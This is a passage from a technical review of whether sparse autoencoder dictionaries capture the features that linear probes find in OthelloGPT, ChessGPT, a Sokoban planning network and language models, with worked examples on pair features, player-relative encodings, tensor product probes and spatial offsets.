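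The gap between reconstruction and the probes is also hard to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues conclude from it that SAEs do not capture all the information in the activations. That is probably right, but their labeling rule discards every feature with a precision below 0.95, and they note that another way of reading the board from the features could give qualitatively different results.

### Why a dictionary might learn pairs

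Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two scores to features for configurations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such features could produce high reconstruction with low coverage, and training might lead to them, as a small example shows.

Suppose a board has only two squares, A and B, and each holds either my disc or their disc, with all four combinations equally common. The network has four perpendicular directions of length one, for "A is mine", "A is theirs", "B is mine" and "B is theirs". It represents each board by adding the two directions that apply.

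A dictionary could learn these four directions as its features. Two of them would then be active on every board, each with a strength of 1, so the sum in the sparsity penalty would be 2. The dictionary could instead learn one feature for each combination, such as "both are mine", and only one feature would be active on each board. Two perpendicular directions of length one add up to a vector of length √2, and features must have length one, so the active feature would need a strength of √2. The sum in the penalty would then be √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the dictionary of pairs has the lower training loss because its penalty is smaller.

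| | Single-square features | Pair features |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 4 | 4 |
| Features active on each board | 2 | 1 |
| Sum in the sparsity penalty | 2 | 1.41 |
| Coverage | 1 | 0.67 |
| Board reconstruction | 1 | 1 |

The coverage of 0.67 comes from using a pair feature as a detector for one square. Whenever "both are mine" fires, A is mine, so the feature's precision is 1. But it misses the boards where A is mine and B is theirs, so its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. For reconstruction, the feature gets two labels, "A is mine" and "B is mine". Exactly one pair feature fires on each board, and its two labels describe the whole board.

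In this example, coverage gives a pair feature the same score as a useless one. A feature that fires on every board has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for "A is mine", so its F1 is also 0.67. Huben's AUROC is higher for the pair feature (0.75) than for the useless one (0.5), but both are below the 0.9 cutoff.

Larger groups of squares would reduce the penalty further. With 64 squares that each hold one of two discs, single-square features give a penalty sum of 64. A dictionary that split the board into eight groups of eight squares, with a feature for every possible arrangement of discs in each group, would need 8 × 256 = 2,048 features, and the penalty sum would fall to 8 × √8, or about 22.6. The largest dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues trained have 8,192 features, which is more than enough. But each feature would be active in only 1 in 128 of the cases in which a given square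 is mine, and coverage would be below 0.02. The real scores are far higher, so SAEs evidently don't group squares to this extent. Real boards also have empty squares, and the discs on neighboring squares are not independent. If A and B matched 90% of the time, "both are mine" would have a recall of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.95 for either square.

*Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) argues that the penalty favors common combinations in SAEs generally, not only in those trained on games, and adds that a dictionary might fail to learn some of the rarer features. The dictionary in the two-square example loses no information, because its pairs still describe every board. But a dictionary that used all its features on common combinations and had none left for a rare piece would lose information about that piece, and board reconstruction would fall too.

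*Sparse autoencoders find composed features* (2024) tests the argument on tiny networks whose true features were chosen in advance. Each input combined one of two "x" features with one of two "y" features, as an object has both a color and a shape. The network compressed the four features into two numbers, and the test was whether SAEs could recover the original features from those numbers. In one experiment, the five SAEs mostly learned combinations, and only one of them found any of the original features.

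Readers objected that this experiment could hardly have ended differently. The x and y features always had equal strengths, so every activation pointed in one of four directions, and those directions were the combinations. One author accepted this criticism. In another experiment the strengths varied independently, and the SAEs learned combinations even more cleanly, although the penalty then favors them by only about 6% on average. One reader replied that the SAEs could not have identified the intended features, because other features could have produced the same activations. This also matters for Othello, because if the activations fit several sets of features equally well, no method that examines only the activations can determine which set the network uses.

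Dropping the penalty would not necessarily help. In the two-square example, an SAE limited to one active feature has to learn pairs, and one allowed two can reconstruct the board perfectly with either dictionary. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) studies SAEs that fix the average number of active features instead of penalizing their strengths. It finds that they mix correlated features if this number is too low or too high, and that most commonly used SAEs set it too low. This fits Quaisley's result, where better ways of enforcing sparsity helped but left most of the facts without a feature.

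### Chess facts that pooling does not recover

Features for configurations of pieces can explain low coverage of single squares, but not every gap in coverage. Karvonen and colleagues also scored the SAEs on chess properties that involve several pieces. The last column shows the best coverage from SAEs trained on a copy of ChessGPT with random weights.

| Property | Linear probe F1 | Reconstruction | Coverage | Coverage, random weights |
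|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The opponent threatens a given square | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| The player can move to a given square | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin on the board | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

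The strongest evidence that dictionaries miss information the network encodes comes from the row on whether the player can give check. A probe can read this fact from the activations with an F1 of 0.93, so the network represents it well, but the best SAE feature reaches only 0.54, barely above the 0.52 from an untrained network. Pooling features lowers the score, because few of them predict the fact with 95% precision. Researchers would hope to find this kind of knowledge in a dictionary, because it depends on the positions of many pieces and the network must work it out from the moves.

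Dictionaries score lower on forks and pins, but these scores are weaker evidence that dictionaries miss what the network encodes. The probes also do badly on them, with F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.68. ChessGPT may not represent forks and pins in a form that a single direction can capture, or may not represent them at all, and in either case a dictionary can't be expected to find them.

The high scores also need careful interpretation. A player usually still has a queen, so a feature can score well on that property by firing almost all the time, and the random network's 0.93 is nearly as high as the trained network's 0.96. The perfect score for check is far above its random baseline, but Kutasov and Steinberg's experiment with the "+" sign suggests that those features respond to the notation rather than the position.

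### The dispute over the missing facts

Much of the argument about Huben's report was over whether the missing facts are a failure. Joseph Bloom, a researcher who had trained SAEs on OthelloGPT himself, objected that "you don't get to pick the ontology", meaning the set of concepts that the network uses to represent the board. People naturally describe a board square by square. A probe is trained to find whatever concept its labels define, so a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network represents it as a unit. Bloom argued that we would need to know much more about how the network computes its moves before expecting a feature for each square. He expected features only for whether a square is a legal move, since that is what the network has to predict.

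Huben agreed that researchers can't choose the concepts, but thought this made the result more worrying. OthelloGPT might represent the board both in human terms and in some alien way, and an SAE might find many interpretable features but still miss the human representation. Huben asked what would follow if the same thing happened in a far more capable AI system. He also accepted that his report was a single demonstration, and toned down its claims.

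Huben did not clearly find the legal-move features that Bloom expected either. Several features seemed to predict whether a move was legal, but their activations showed that some detected empty squares. Legal moves always go to empty squares, so these features scored well without detecting whether a move would trap discs.

There is good evidence that OthelloGPT uses the state of each square. Bloom's objection would be very strong if the network stored this information but never used it. As Zhang describes, Nanda and colleagues edited the activations along the directions their probes had found for individual squares, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. A complete account of the network should therefore include the state of each square in some form, but it need not have a separate feature for each one. In the two-square example, the same edit would work whether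 a dictionary had learned pairs or single squares, because the edit acts on the network and not on the dictionary.

Bloom also made a second argument that is harder to reconcile with the first. He noted that the sparsity penalty pushes an SAE toward features such as "A and B", even if the network represents A by itself. In that case, the ontology comes from the SAE, and a missing feature for A is no evidence about the network's own concepts. Bloom therefore predicted that combinations of features should classify the board well even where single features do not. Karvonen and colleagues' reconstruction scores later supported this prediction for Othello discs and, to a lesser extent, for chess pieces.

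More recent evidence also suggests that the choice of SAE matters a lot. Cao and colleagues compared eight types of SAE, using versions with similar average numbers of active features (184 to 260), and the scores for reconstructing the board still ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. The network was the same each time, so the gaps in the worst dictionary came from the dictionary itself. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since five of the SAEs learned from raw activations and three from rescaled ones.

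Classifying discs as "mine" or "theirs" adds a further complication because the same disc changes category every turn. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by using only positions where White is about to move.

### Middle layers and late layers

The layer also affects how many facts a dictionary seems to miss. Huben's first result came from layer 6, where the probes did well. When he tried other layers, he found the most single-square features in layers 2 and 3, with as many as 30 in layer 3. Untying the weights helped mainly in layers 2 to 4. Another researcher using SAEs on the original OthelloGPT saw a similar pattern, with single-square features more common in the middle layers and features for combinations of neighboring squares more common in later ones.

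In Zhang's smaller Othello network, linear probes recovered the board more accurately in later layers, even though fewer SAE features there had a near-perfect simple description. Probe accuracy rose from 79.0% in layer 0 to 98.0% in layer 4, then slipped to 96.8% in layer 5, while the share of features with such a description fell steadily over the same layers.

One likely reason is that the network uses the board to work out which moves are legal, and its last layers mostly need the result. Information about individual squares may remain in the activations as a faint signal, which a probe can amplify if there is little noise. Leaving that signal out adds little to an SAE's squared error, so training does little to make the SAE learn a feature for it. It is unclear whether this explains the whole difference, but a study that trains dictionaries only where probes work best, as Huben's first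 experiment did, will probably understate how well dictionaries can do.

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, present a more favorable picture of SAEs on an OthelloGPT network. They trained SAEs from ten random starting points and mapped which squares the best features tracked. In layer 1 these were mostly corners and edges, and in layers 2 and 4 the center became more prominent. They conclude that SAEs separate the network's concepts better than linear probes do. But for the SAE maps they counted features that classify a square with an AUROC above 0.7, a much lower threshold than Huben's, while for the probe maps they counted neurons whose weights point in roughly the same direction as a probe. Differences between the maps may come from these different methods.

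More interestingly, Du and colleagues found features associated with stable discs, which cannot change color for the rest of the game. A disc in a corner is always stable, and a disc on the edge is stable if it is next to another stable disc. Layers 2 to 4 had the most of these features. One feature in layer 2 predicted with an AUROC of 0.95 whether the disc in a particular corner was stable.

This feature may detect an occupied corner more than it detects stability. Its AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.91, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.86 along the edge leading away from that corner, and another feature shows almost the same decline along a different edge. A feature that only detects whether a corner is occupied would probably show this pattern, because a stable disc on an edge requires an occupied corner, but discs farther from that corner can still be unstable. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their stability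 features vary between starting points and may combine simpler features for edges and corners. If so, their SAEs found features that are useful for determining stability, but not a feature for stability itself.

### Illegal moves

Cao and colleagues test whether dictionaries capture the rules of Othello as well as the board. Their detector for illegal moves uses no legality labels. It measures how far the activations shift between moves, because these shifts tend to be unusually small after an illegal move. It compares the four shifts starting at a suspect move with the four before it, so it can't classify the move until a few more have been played.

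A gated SAE, which computes separately whether a feature is active and how strong it should be, raised the detector's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.75. A linear probe trained with labels reached 0.94, so the network's activations contain far more information about legality than the detector extracts, with or without an SAE.

Part of the gap between 0.75 and 0.94 comes from differences between the detector and the probe rather than from the dictionary. The detector reduces 8,192 feature strengths to a single distance, which discards most of the information in them, while the probe has the advantage of labeled examples. Even the raw activations, which contain everything the probe uses, score only 0.68 with this detector. The detector also did worst on the simplest rule. On raw activations, it scored 0.76 for moves that trap no discs but only 0.60 for moves onto an occupied square, although a program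 can recognize an occupied square just by looking through the earlier moves.

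## Whether relative and compositional encodings defeat sparse dictionaries

A search for a board fact can fail because the dictionary lacks it, or because the researcher describes the fact differently from the way the network stores it. The second happened with OthelloGPT. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the paper that introduced the network, reported that linear probes read the board poorly, while non-linear probes, which are small neural networks, read it well. The network seemed to store the board in a form that no single direction could capture, which would have been a problem for dictionaries because their features are directions.

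### Mine and theirs

Those probes had to label each square black, white or empty. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then worked almost perfectly.

| Probe and labels | First layer | Fifth layer | Last layer |
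|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% | 74.4% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical accuracies for the owner labels and finds that they work even in a one-layer version of the network.

The 75% ceiling in the first row is roughly the score of a probe that identifies every empty square and guesses the disc colors. A full game goes from 4 discs to 64, so on average about 46% of the squares are empty. Guessing half of the other 54% correctly brings the total to 73%.

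Color is hard for a linear probe because it depends on two facts at once. Let m be 1 if the disc on d3 is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let p be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m and p match and white when they differ. If the activations store m and p along two directions, a linear probe can only compute

a·m + b·p + k

for some numbers a, b and k. For a black disc the result is k + a + b or k − a − b, and for a white disc it is k + a − b or k − a + b. Both pairs average k, so no cutoff can put both black cases on one side and both white cases on the other. A non-linear probe can multiply m by p, which is presumably how the original ones succeeded.

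The network also uses these owner directions, which Nanda and colleagues changed to make the board edits mentioned above. On 1,000 positions, the edits cut the average number of errors in the network's predicted moves, judged against the edited board, from 2.72 to 0.10.

The same mismatch can ruin the score of a dictionary feature. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 positions with a disc on d3, half of them on each player's turn, with both colors equally common on both turns. A feature fires exactly when the disc on d3 is mine. A researcher who expects absolute colors scores it as a detector for "black on d3":

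| Positions in the sample | Firings | Firings on a black disc | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players' turns | 500 | 250 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Black's turns only | 250 | 250 | 1 | 1 |
| White's turns only | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over both players' turns, the feature has an F1 of 0.5, lower than the 0.67 for a useless feature that fires on all 1,000 positions. Yet it perfectly detects black discs on Black's turns and white discs on White's turns.

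Board reconstruction scores would fall even further, because the metric uses only features with a precision of at least 0.95. If a dictionary had a perfect "mine" feature and a perfect "theirs" feature for every square, none of them would reach that precision when scored against absolute colors on both players' turns. The dictionary would score zero even though it represents the whole board.

Karvonen and colleagues noticed that their interpretable features usually follow the player to move. A feature might detect "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". They kept only positions from just before White's move, where "mine" and "white" mean the same thing, so their scores don't penalize relative features but also can't distinguish them from absolute ones.

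A sparse dictionary can learn a relative encoding, since "mine on d3" is a single direction like any other. The difficulty is choosing the right labels for scoring its features. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, though they add that labeling by owner makes sense in hindsight because Othello is symmetric between the players. An SAE needs no labels, so it could learn "mine" features before anyone had thought of that labeling, but a researcher who then scored them by color would reject them.

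### Building a fact from a square and an owner

"Theirs on d3" combines a square with an owner, and a network could build it from reusable vectors for each. But adding the vectors is not enough. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) note in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that the sum of a "duck" vector and a "capybara" vector is the same whichever animal is perched on the other. Likewise, the sum of "d3", "d4", "mine" and "theirs" does not specify who owns which disc.

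Wattenberg and Viégas survey several ways a network could track such relationships and how each would affect a dictionary. One way is to transform a vector y with a fixed matrix A before adding it to another vector x, giving x + Ay. A dictionary trained on such sums would probably learn every concept v twice, once as v and once as Av. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates "echo" features and suspect that the best copy for predicting a network's behavior may not be the best one for changing it.

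A network could also multiply the vectors, in which case m concepts can produce up to m² combined features. A dictionary might learn features for "inspiring" and "architecture" but not for "inspiring architecture", because the combination appears too rarely in the training data. Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural, but they cite a possible example in the dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, which has separate features for prepositions in scientific contexts and in discussions of poetry but no single feature for English prepositions.

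The number of combinations should be less of a problem in games than in language. A dictionary with several thousand features could have one for each of the 192 combinations of square and state in Othello, most of which are common, or for each of the 768 combinations of piece and square in chess. In language, a thousand adjectives and ten thousand nouns would make ten million pairs, most of them rare.

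Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether OthelloGPT's board can be broken into squares and owners. In a tensor product representation, each square s has a vector r_s and each state c (mine, theirs or empty) has a vector f_c. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other gives a table of numbers, r_s f_cᵀ. The table for the whole board, called the binding matrix, is the sum over all squares:

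B = Σ_s r_s f_{y(s)}ᵀ

where y(s) is the actual state of square s. To check whether square s is in state c, one computes

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

As a small example, take only the squares d3 and d4, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only the states "mine" and "theirs", also with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If d3 is mine and d4 is theirs, B has a row for each square and a column for each owner:

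| | mine | theirs |
|---|---|---|
| d3 | 1 | 0 |
| d4 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying by the vector for d3 picks out the first row, and multiplying by the vector for "mine" picks out the first column, so the score for "d3 is mine" is 1. The score for "d3 is theirs" is 0. If the square vectors have fewer entries than there are squares, the rows overlap and the scores are approximate.

Lee and colleagues had no labeled binding matrices for OthelloGPT's activations, so they trained a probe to compute one from each activation vector h with a learned linear map. The probe learns the square and state vectors at the same time. With square vectors of 52 numbers and state vectors of 2, it read the board with 99% accuracy, matching ordinary linear probes while using 57.5% as many parameters. When they compressed the linear probes to the same size with a standard low-rank approximation, their accuracy fell to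 85%.

These numbers are weaker evidence for composition than they look. The linear probes use three directions per square, but two are enough because choosing among three states depends only on the differences between their scores. Dropping the redundant direction reduces the probes to 67% of their size, so only the step from 67% to 57.5% comes from representing 64 squares in 52 dimensions. The low-rank approximation was also at a disadvantage because it compressed probes that were already trained, while the tensor product probe was optimized for accuracy at its final size.

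A bigger problem is that high probe accuracy doesn't show that the network builds its board from parts. In a control experiment, Lee and colleagues gave each combination of a square and a state its own random vector and encoded each board as the sum of the 64 vectors that applied. This encoding has no reusable components for squares or owners, yet a tensor product probe trained on it also reached 99% accuracy.

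The square vectors are better evidence. For each square, Lee and colleagues found the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60% of these were true neighbors on the board. The random encoding produced many more unrelated squares. The row and column distances between two squares explained 54% of the variation in the similarity of their vectors, compared with 24% for the random encoding. OthelloGPT's directions for different squares are evidently related in a way that reflects the board's layout.

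Lee and colleagues also used the probe to edit the board, and the network's moves then fit the edited board with almost no errors, even when several squares were changed at once. But ordinary linear probes did about equally well, and for each position they tried many combinations of edit strengths. The edits confirm that the probe found directions the network uses, but they give no reason to prefer the tensor product description of those directions. Lee and colleagues decline to claim that OthelloGPT natively stores the board in this form.

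Even if it did, a dictionary could still recover the board. Each entry of B is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and the score for a given square and state is a weighted sum of the entries of B. The score is therefore also a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so "theirs on d3" still has a linear direction. Lee and colleagues computed these directions from their probe and found that the directions closely matched the linear probes they had trained separately. A dictionary could have one feature for each combination of square and state and lose no information about the board, but it would not record that "theirs on d3" and "theirs on d4" share an owner, or that d3 and d4 are adjacent.

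Composition can therefore explain why a dictionary is long and repetitive, but not why a common fact such as "theirs on d3" would be missing. The pressure to merge frequent combinations of discs into one feature, as in the two-square example above, better explains that absence.

### Neurons that follow rules

The network may also represent patterns larger than a single square. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for these patterns in MLP neurons, without training a dictionary. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron, as Zhang did for dictionary features, using a similar list of facts about the board and the last move but limiting each tree to four levels.

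In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Following a tree's branches to a strong activation gives a rule such as "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is theirs, and the one after that is mine". When those conditions hold, the empty square is a legal move.

Singh and colleagues checked whether the network depends on these neurons. The network still chose legal moves accurately when they replaced the neurons' activations with the trees' predictions, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they deleted the neurons. For each playable square, they then picked two patterns that each make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons associated with one of them. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 28.7% of positions where only that pattern applied, compared with 9.4% of positions where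 only the other pattern applied. The neurons carry out their rules to some extent, but other parts of the network must also contribute, because the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in most positions.

This supports Bloom's point that researchers can't choose the network's concepts. By layer 5, OthelloGPT works largely with patterns of several squares, and a dictionary trained there could reasonably learn those patterns. But nearly half of the neurons in that layer already have a short description, which complicates the case for dictionaries in games. The standard for those descriptions is much looser than Zhang's F1 of 0.99, so the two studies don't show whether dictionary features or neurons are clearer. Fitting the same trees to both in the same layer would be an easy way to compare them.

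Singh and colleagues ran another test that bears on echo features. They trained a linear probe at the end of layer 5, and it identified the state of a square with 99.4% accuracy. A linear probe needs two directions to distinguish three states, so they removed both from the activations and trained a new probe. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, no better than random guessing, and they concluded that the network has only one representation of the board.

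The 33% is oddly low. Squares outside the center are empty about half the time on average, so a probe with no information could score about 49% by always predicting "empty". Either the test data balanced the three states or something went wrong in the retraining. Still, the new probe should have found a second linear copy of the board if there were one in that layer. Echo features of the board are therefore unlikely there, though a non-linear copy could have survived.

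The test can locate information in the network, but it can't show how the network itself divides that information into features. In the two-square example, removing the direction that separates "A is mine" from "A is theirs" would erase the information about who owns A, whether we describe the network with single squares or with pairs.

Nanda and colleagues found another sign that single squares don't fully explain the network's moves. From around the middle of the game, the network often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. It may be using shortcuts late in the game, when many of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. But editing its internal representation of the board still changed its moves in these positions, so it was still using that representation.

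### Circles and curves in language models

These difficulties also arise in language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week, and also the months, in a circle in calendar order. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. A circle can meet this definition because its horizontal and vertical coordinates constrain each other. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use the circles for arithmetic with days and months.

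Engels and colleagues found the circles with SAEs, by grouping features that point in similar directions. They argue that the sparsity penalty makes an SAE cover a circle with many features, even though it fits in two dimensions. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the penalty is lower with one feature per day than with features along the two axes. Feature strengths can't be negative, so the axes would need four features, for right, left, up and down. Most days would activate two of them, and the strengths would sum to about 1.27 on average across the days. With one feature per day, only one feature is active at a time and the sum is 1.

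The seven features for days of the week would be easy to interpret, since "Tuesday" would fire on Tuesdays. The order of the days would appear only in the angles between the features. Neighboring days would have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and days three apart would have a similarity of −0.90. A person reading the features one at a time could name all seven but would not see that they form a circle.

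For weekdays, that may not be much of a loss. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a model uses the space between two days on the circle. When they moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations steadily around the circle at an early layer, its output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They also checked whether the gaps store the time of day. Mentioning a time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by more than an hour.

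Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle of weekdays behaves like seven separate states. If they are right, one feature per day is a good description of what the model does. They caution that weekdays are discrete to begin with, so continuous quantities may behave differently.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines something closer to a continuous quantity, the number of characters in the current line of text. Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks this count to predict where lines will end in fixed-width text. It stores the count along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between counts from 1 to 150. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activations with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

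In a dictionary with 10 million features, ten represent the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and for most counts two are active at once. Together they reconstruct the curve closely. If a researcher scored the 35-to-55 feature as a detector for "exactly 42 characters", its precision would be only 1/21, or about 0.05, assuming all counts were equally common. Like "black on d3", this label would make a good feature look useless. It would also be more precise than the model's own representation of the count, since probes trained to read the exact count were off by about 5 characters.

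Gurnee and colleagues had a similar experience with their own labels. They first tried probes and interventions without looking at dictionary features, and made little progress. They later realized that they had been probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. Dictionary features then helped them find better quantities to probe for. Dictionaries could also have had this advantage over probes in Othello.

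The features were less useful for explaining how the model uses the count. An attention head detects that the line is almost full by rotating the curve for the current count so that it lines up, at a small offset, with a similar curve for the line width. Described in terms of features, the same operation is a large set of interactions between pairs of ranges. Gurnee and colleagues call this fragmentation a "complexity tax". T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that SAE features in open models also recover the position in the line, but that automatically generated labels often miss what the features do in counting.

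### Dictionaries designed for structure

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe two good ways for a dictionary to represent a curve. A small group of features can span the space that contains the curve, with the whole group available at every point, or many features can each cover one stretch of the curve. They found that real SAEs mix the two, with redundant features that overlap unevenly, and call this "dilution".

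One proposal is to recover the curves afterwards by grouping features according to which ones tend to fire together and which ones tend not to. On synthetic data built from known shapes, this method grouped the features correctly and recovered the shapes. Its proponents consider it the best current option for language models but an unreliable one, because some features respond to several unrelated things.

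Bhalla and colleagues also argue that many reported failures of SAEs come from reading features one at a time. This is difficult to test in a language model because nobody has a list of the true shapes. Chess would allow a sharper test, since probes detect well whether the player can give check, while dictionaries mostly missed it. If groups of features that fire together did recover this property, the problem would be how researchers read the dictionary. If they didn't, the problem would more likely be the dictionary itself.

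Other researchers build the structure into the dictionary from the start. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, lists designs with multidimensional features, features nested at different scales, and parent features that control their children. Lee and colleagues object that dictionaries designed around geometry ignore binding, which is how parts such as a square and an owner combine.

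One design in the survey, which uses Kronecker factorization, may come closer. It builds a large set of features from products of smaller sets, much as a tensor product combines 64 squares with three states. Lee and colleagues had to specify the board's division into squares and states when they built their probe. A factored dictionary trained on OthelloGPT would have to learn this structure without being given it, and a program could check the learned factors against the true board.

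## Whether spatially distributed encodings defeat sparse dictionaries

OthelloGPT represents the whole board in one activation vector. A convolutional network keeps a separate vector for every square, so it can spread a fact over several squares or store it at a square other than the one it concerns. A dictionary that receives one square's vector at a time might then miss that fact. The Sokoban network is a good test case because researchers have trained dictionaries on it and have also worked out, without dictionaries, much of what it computes.

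### A plan laid out over the board

The network receives a grid of 10 by 10 squares, including a border of walls. It runs its three layers of 32 channels three times before every move. The filters in these layers cover 3 by 3 squares, so information travels one square at a time, except through a shortcut that sends each channel's average and maximum over the board to every square. A final block combines all the squares of the last layer to choose the move.

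Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained and studied a similar network. They tested whether linear probes could predict, for each square, the direction in which the character will next push a box off it, if it ever does. One probe used only the 32 numbers at that square, and another used the three-by-three patch around it. In the second layer, F1 averaged 0.92 over the four directions with the single square and 0.93 with the patch, so each part of the plan is encoded almost entirely at its own square.

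The results are less clear in the first and third layers, where the averages are 0.84 for the single square and 0.92 for the patch. The patch could score higher even if the network doesn't spread each fact over several squares, because boxes follow continuous paths, so a planned push on the next square is a clue to what will happen on this one.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as an ordered list of moves. Probes given a whole layer's activations predicted the move several steps ahead only a little better than probes given the raw board, so the plan seems to be a map of arrows with no explicit record of their order. To check that the network follows this map, the researchers built 200 levels in which a box could take a short or a long route, and added the probes' directions to the activations at a few squares. This made the network take the long route in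 56% to 81% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions.

Taufeeque and colleagues showed in their path-channel study that reading the map doesn't require probes. Twenty of the network's 96 channels each mark the squares from which the character will push a box in one direction. Ten do the same for the character's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of its path and a "right" channel on the next two. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

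Erasing what these 59 path channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Editing the channels also steered the network at least as well as editing along the probes' directions. On a lenient test, which counts a success if the edit can force any alternative move, the box channels scored 86.3% and the box probe 82.5%, a difference within the margin of error. For the character's moves, the channels scored 53.2% and the probe 20.7%.

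Some labels are better supported than others. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from yes-or-no facts about the current board and the moves that followed. The correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.66 for the box channels but 0.48 for the combined ones, not much higher than the 0.40 for channels they couldn't label. They consider these figures lower bounds because yes-or-no facts can't capture gradual changes in activation. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar box and character channels.

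### What the dictionaries found

A year before the path-channel study, Taufeeque and colleagues had trained SAEs on the same network. Each SAE received the 32 activations at one square and had 512, 1,024 or 2,048 features, of which it kept only the strongest 4, 8, 12 or 16 at each square. They selected SAEs that explained more than 90% of the variance in the activations and had features they could interpret by eye.

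Every interpretable feature they found was already present in a single channel. The published examples come from an SAE on the last layer that keeps eight features per square. They cover targets, solved and unsolved squares, and the character's next move. These are most of the scores:

| Concept | Channel recall | Feature recall | Channel F1 | Feature F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 97.7% | 98.1% | 0.978 | 0.980 |
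| Target or box not yet matched up | 90.8% | 86.6% | 0.928 | 0.907 |
| Target with a box on it | 94.6% | 91.5% | 0.930 | 0.916 |
| Next move is down | 80.8% | 79.1% | 0.887 | 0.876 |
| Next move is left | 84.6% | 63.2% | 0.851 | 0.762 |
| Next move is right | 86.9% | 78.5% | 0.917 | 0.858 |

For the four next-move concepts, the features' F1 was on average 5.9 percentage points lower than the channels', mostly because of lower recall. The feature for "left" is more precise than the channel, at 96.1% against 85.5%, but it misses over a third of the left moves.

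The size of the dictionary may explain this. An SAE that copied the channels would need 64 features, one for the positive and one for the negative values of each channel. The actual SAEs had at least eight times as many, which leaves plenty of room for feature splitting. Keeping only the eight strongest features also sets the ninth to zero, even if it is correct.

The second and third rows of the table show that the dictionary is mildly useful for separating two concepts that share a channel. The channel is positive on unsolved squares and negative on solved ones. Feature strengths cannot be negative, so the SAE had to represent the two concepts as separate features, each with one meaning, though with slightly lower F1.

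The next-move features are also relevant to spatial encoding, because the next move is a fact about the whole board. The channels that match these features have the same numbers as four channels that the later study describes as "pooled". The network works out the next move at the character's square and then copies it to every other square, so a dictionary that receives only one square can learn the next move at any square.

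### A feature one square off

The first row of the table depends on a correction for spatial offset. Suppose a level has four targets, no two of them side by side, and a feature fires on the square immediately to the right of each one. If a program counts only firings that land on a target, the feature's precision and recall are both zero. Firing on four of the 64 playable squares at random would do better, with an expected precision of about 6%. If the program shifts its labels one square to the right, the feature's precision and recall are both 100%.

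The actual target feature and the channel it matches are both off by one square vertically. An automated search that didn't account for this shift would probably have rejected one of the cleanest features in the dictionary. The error would be like scoring a "mine" feature against black discs, except that the label would have the wrong location.

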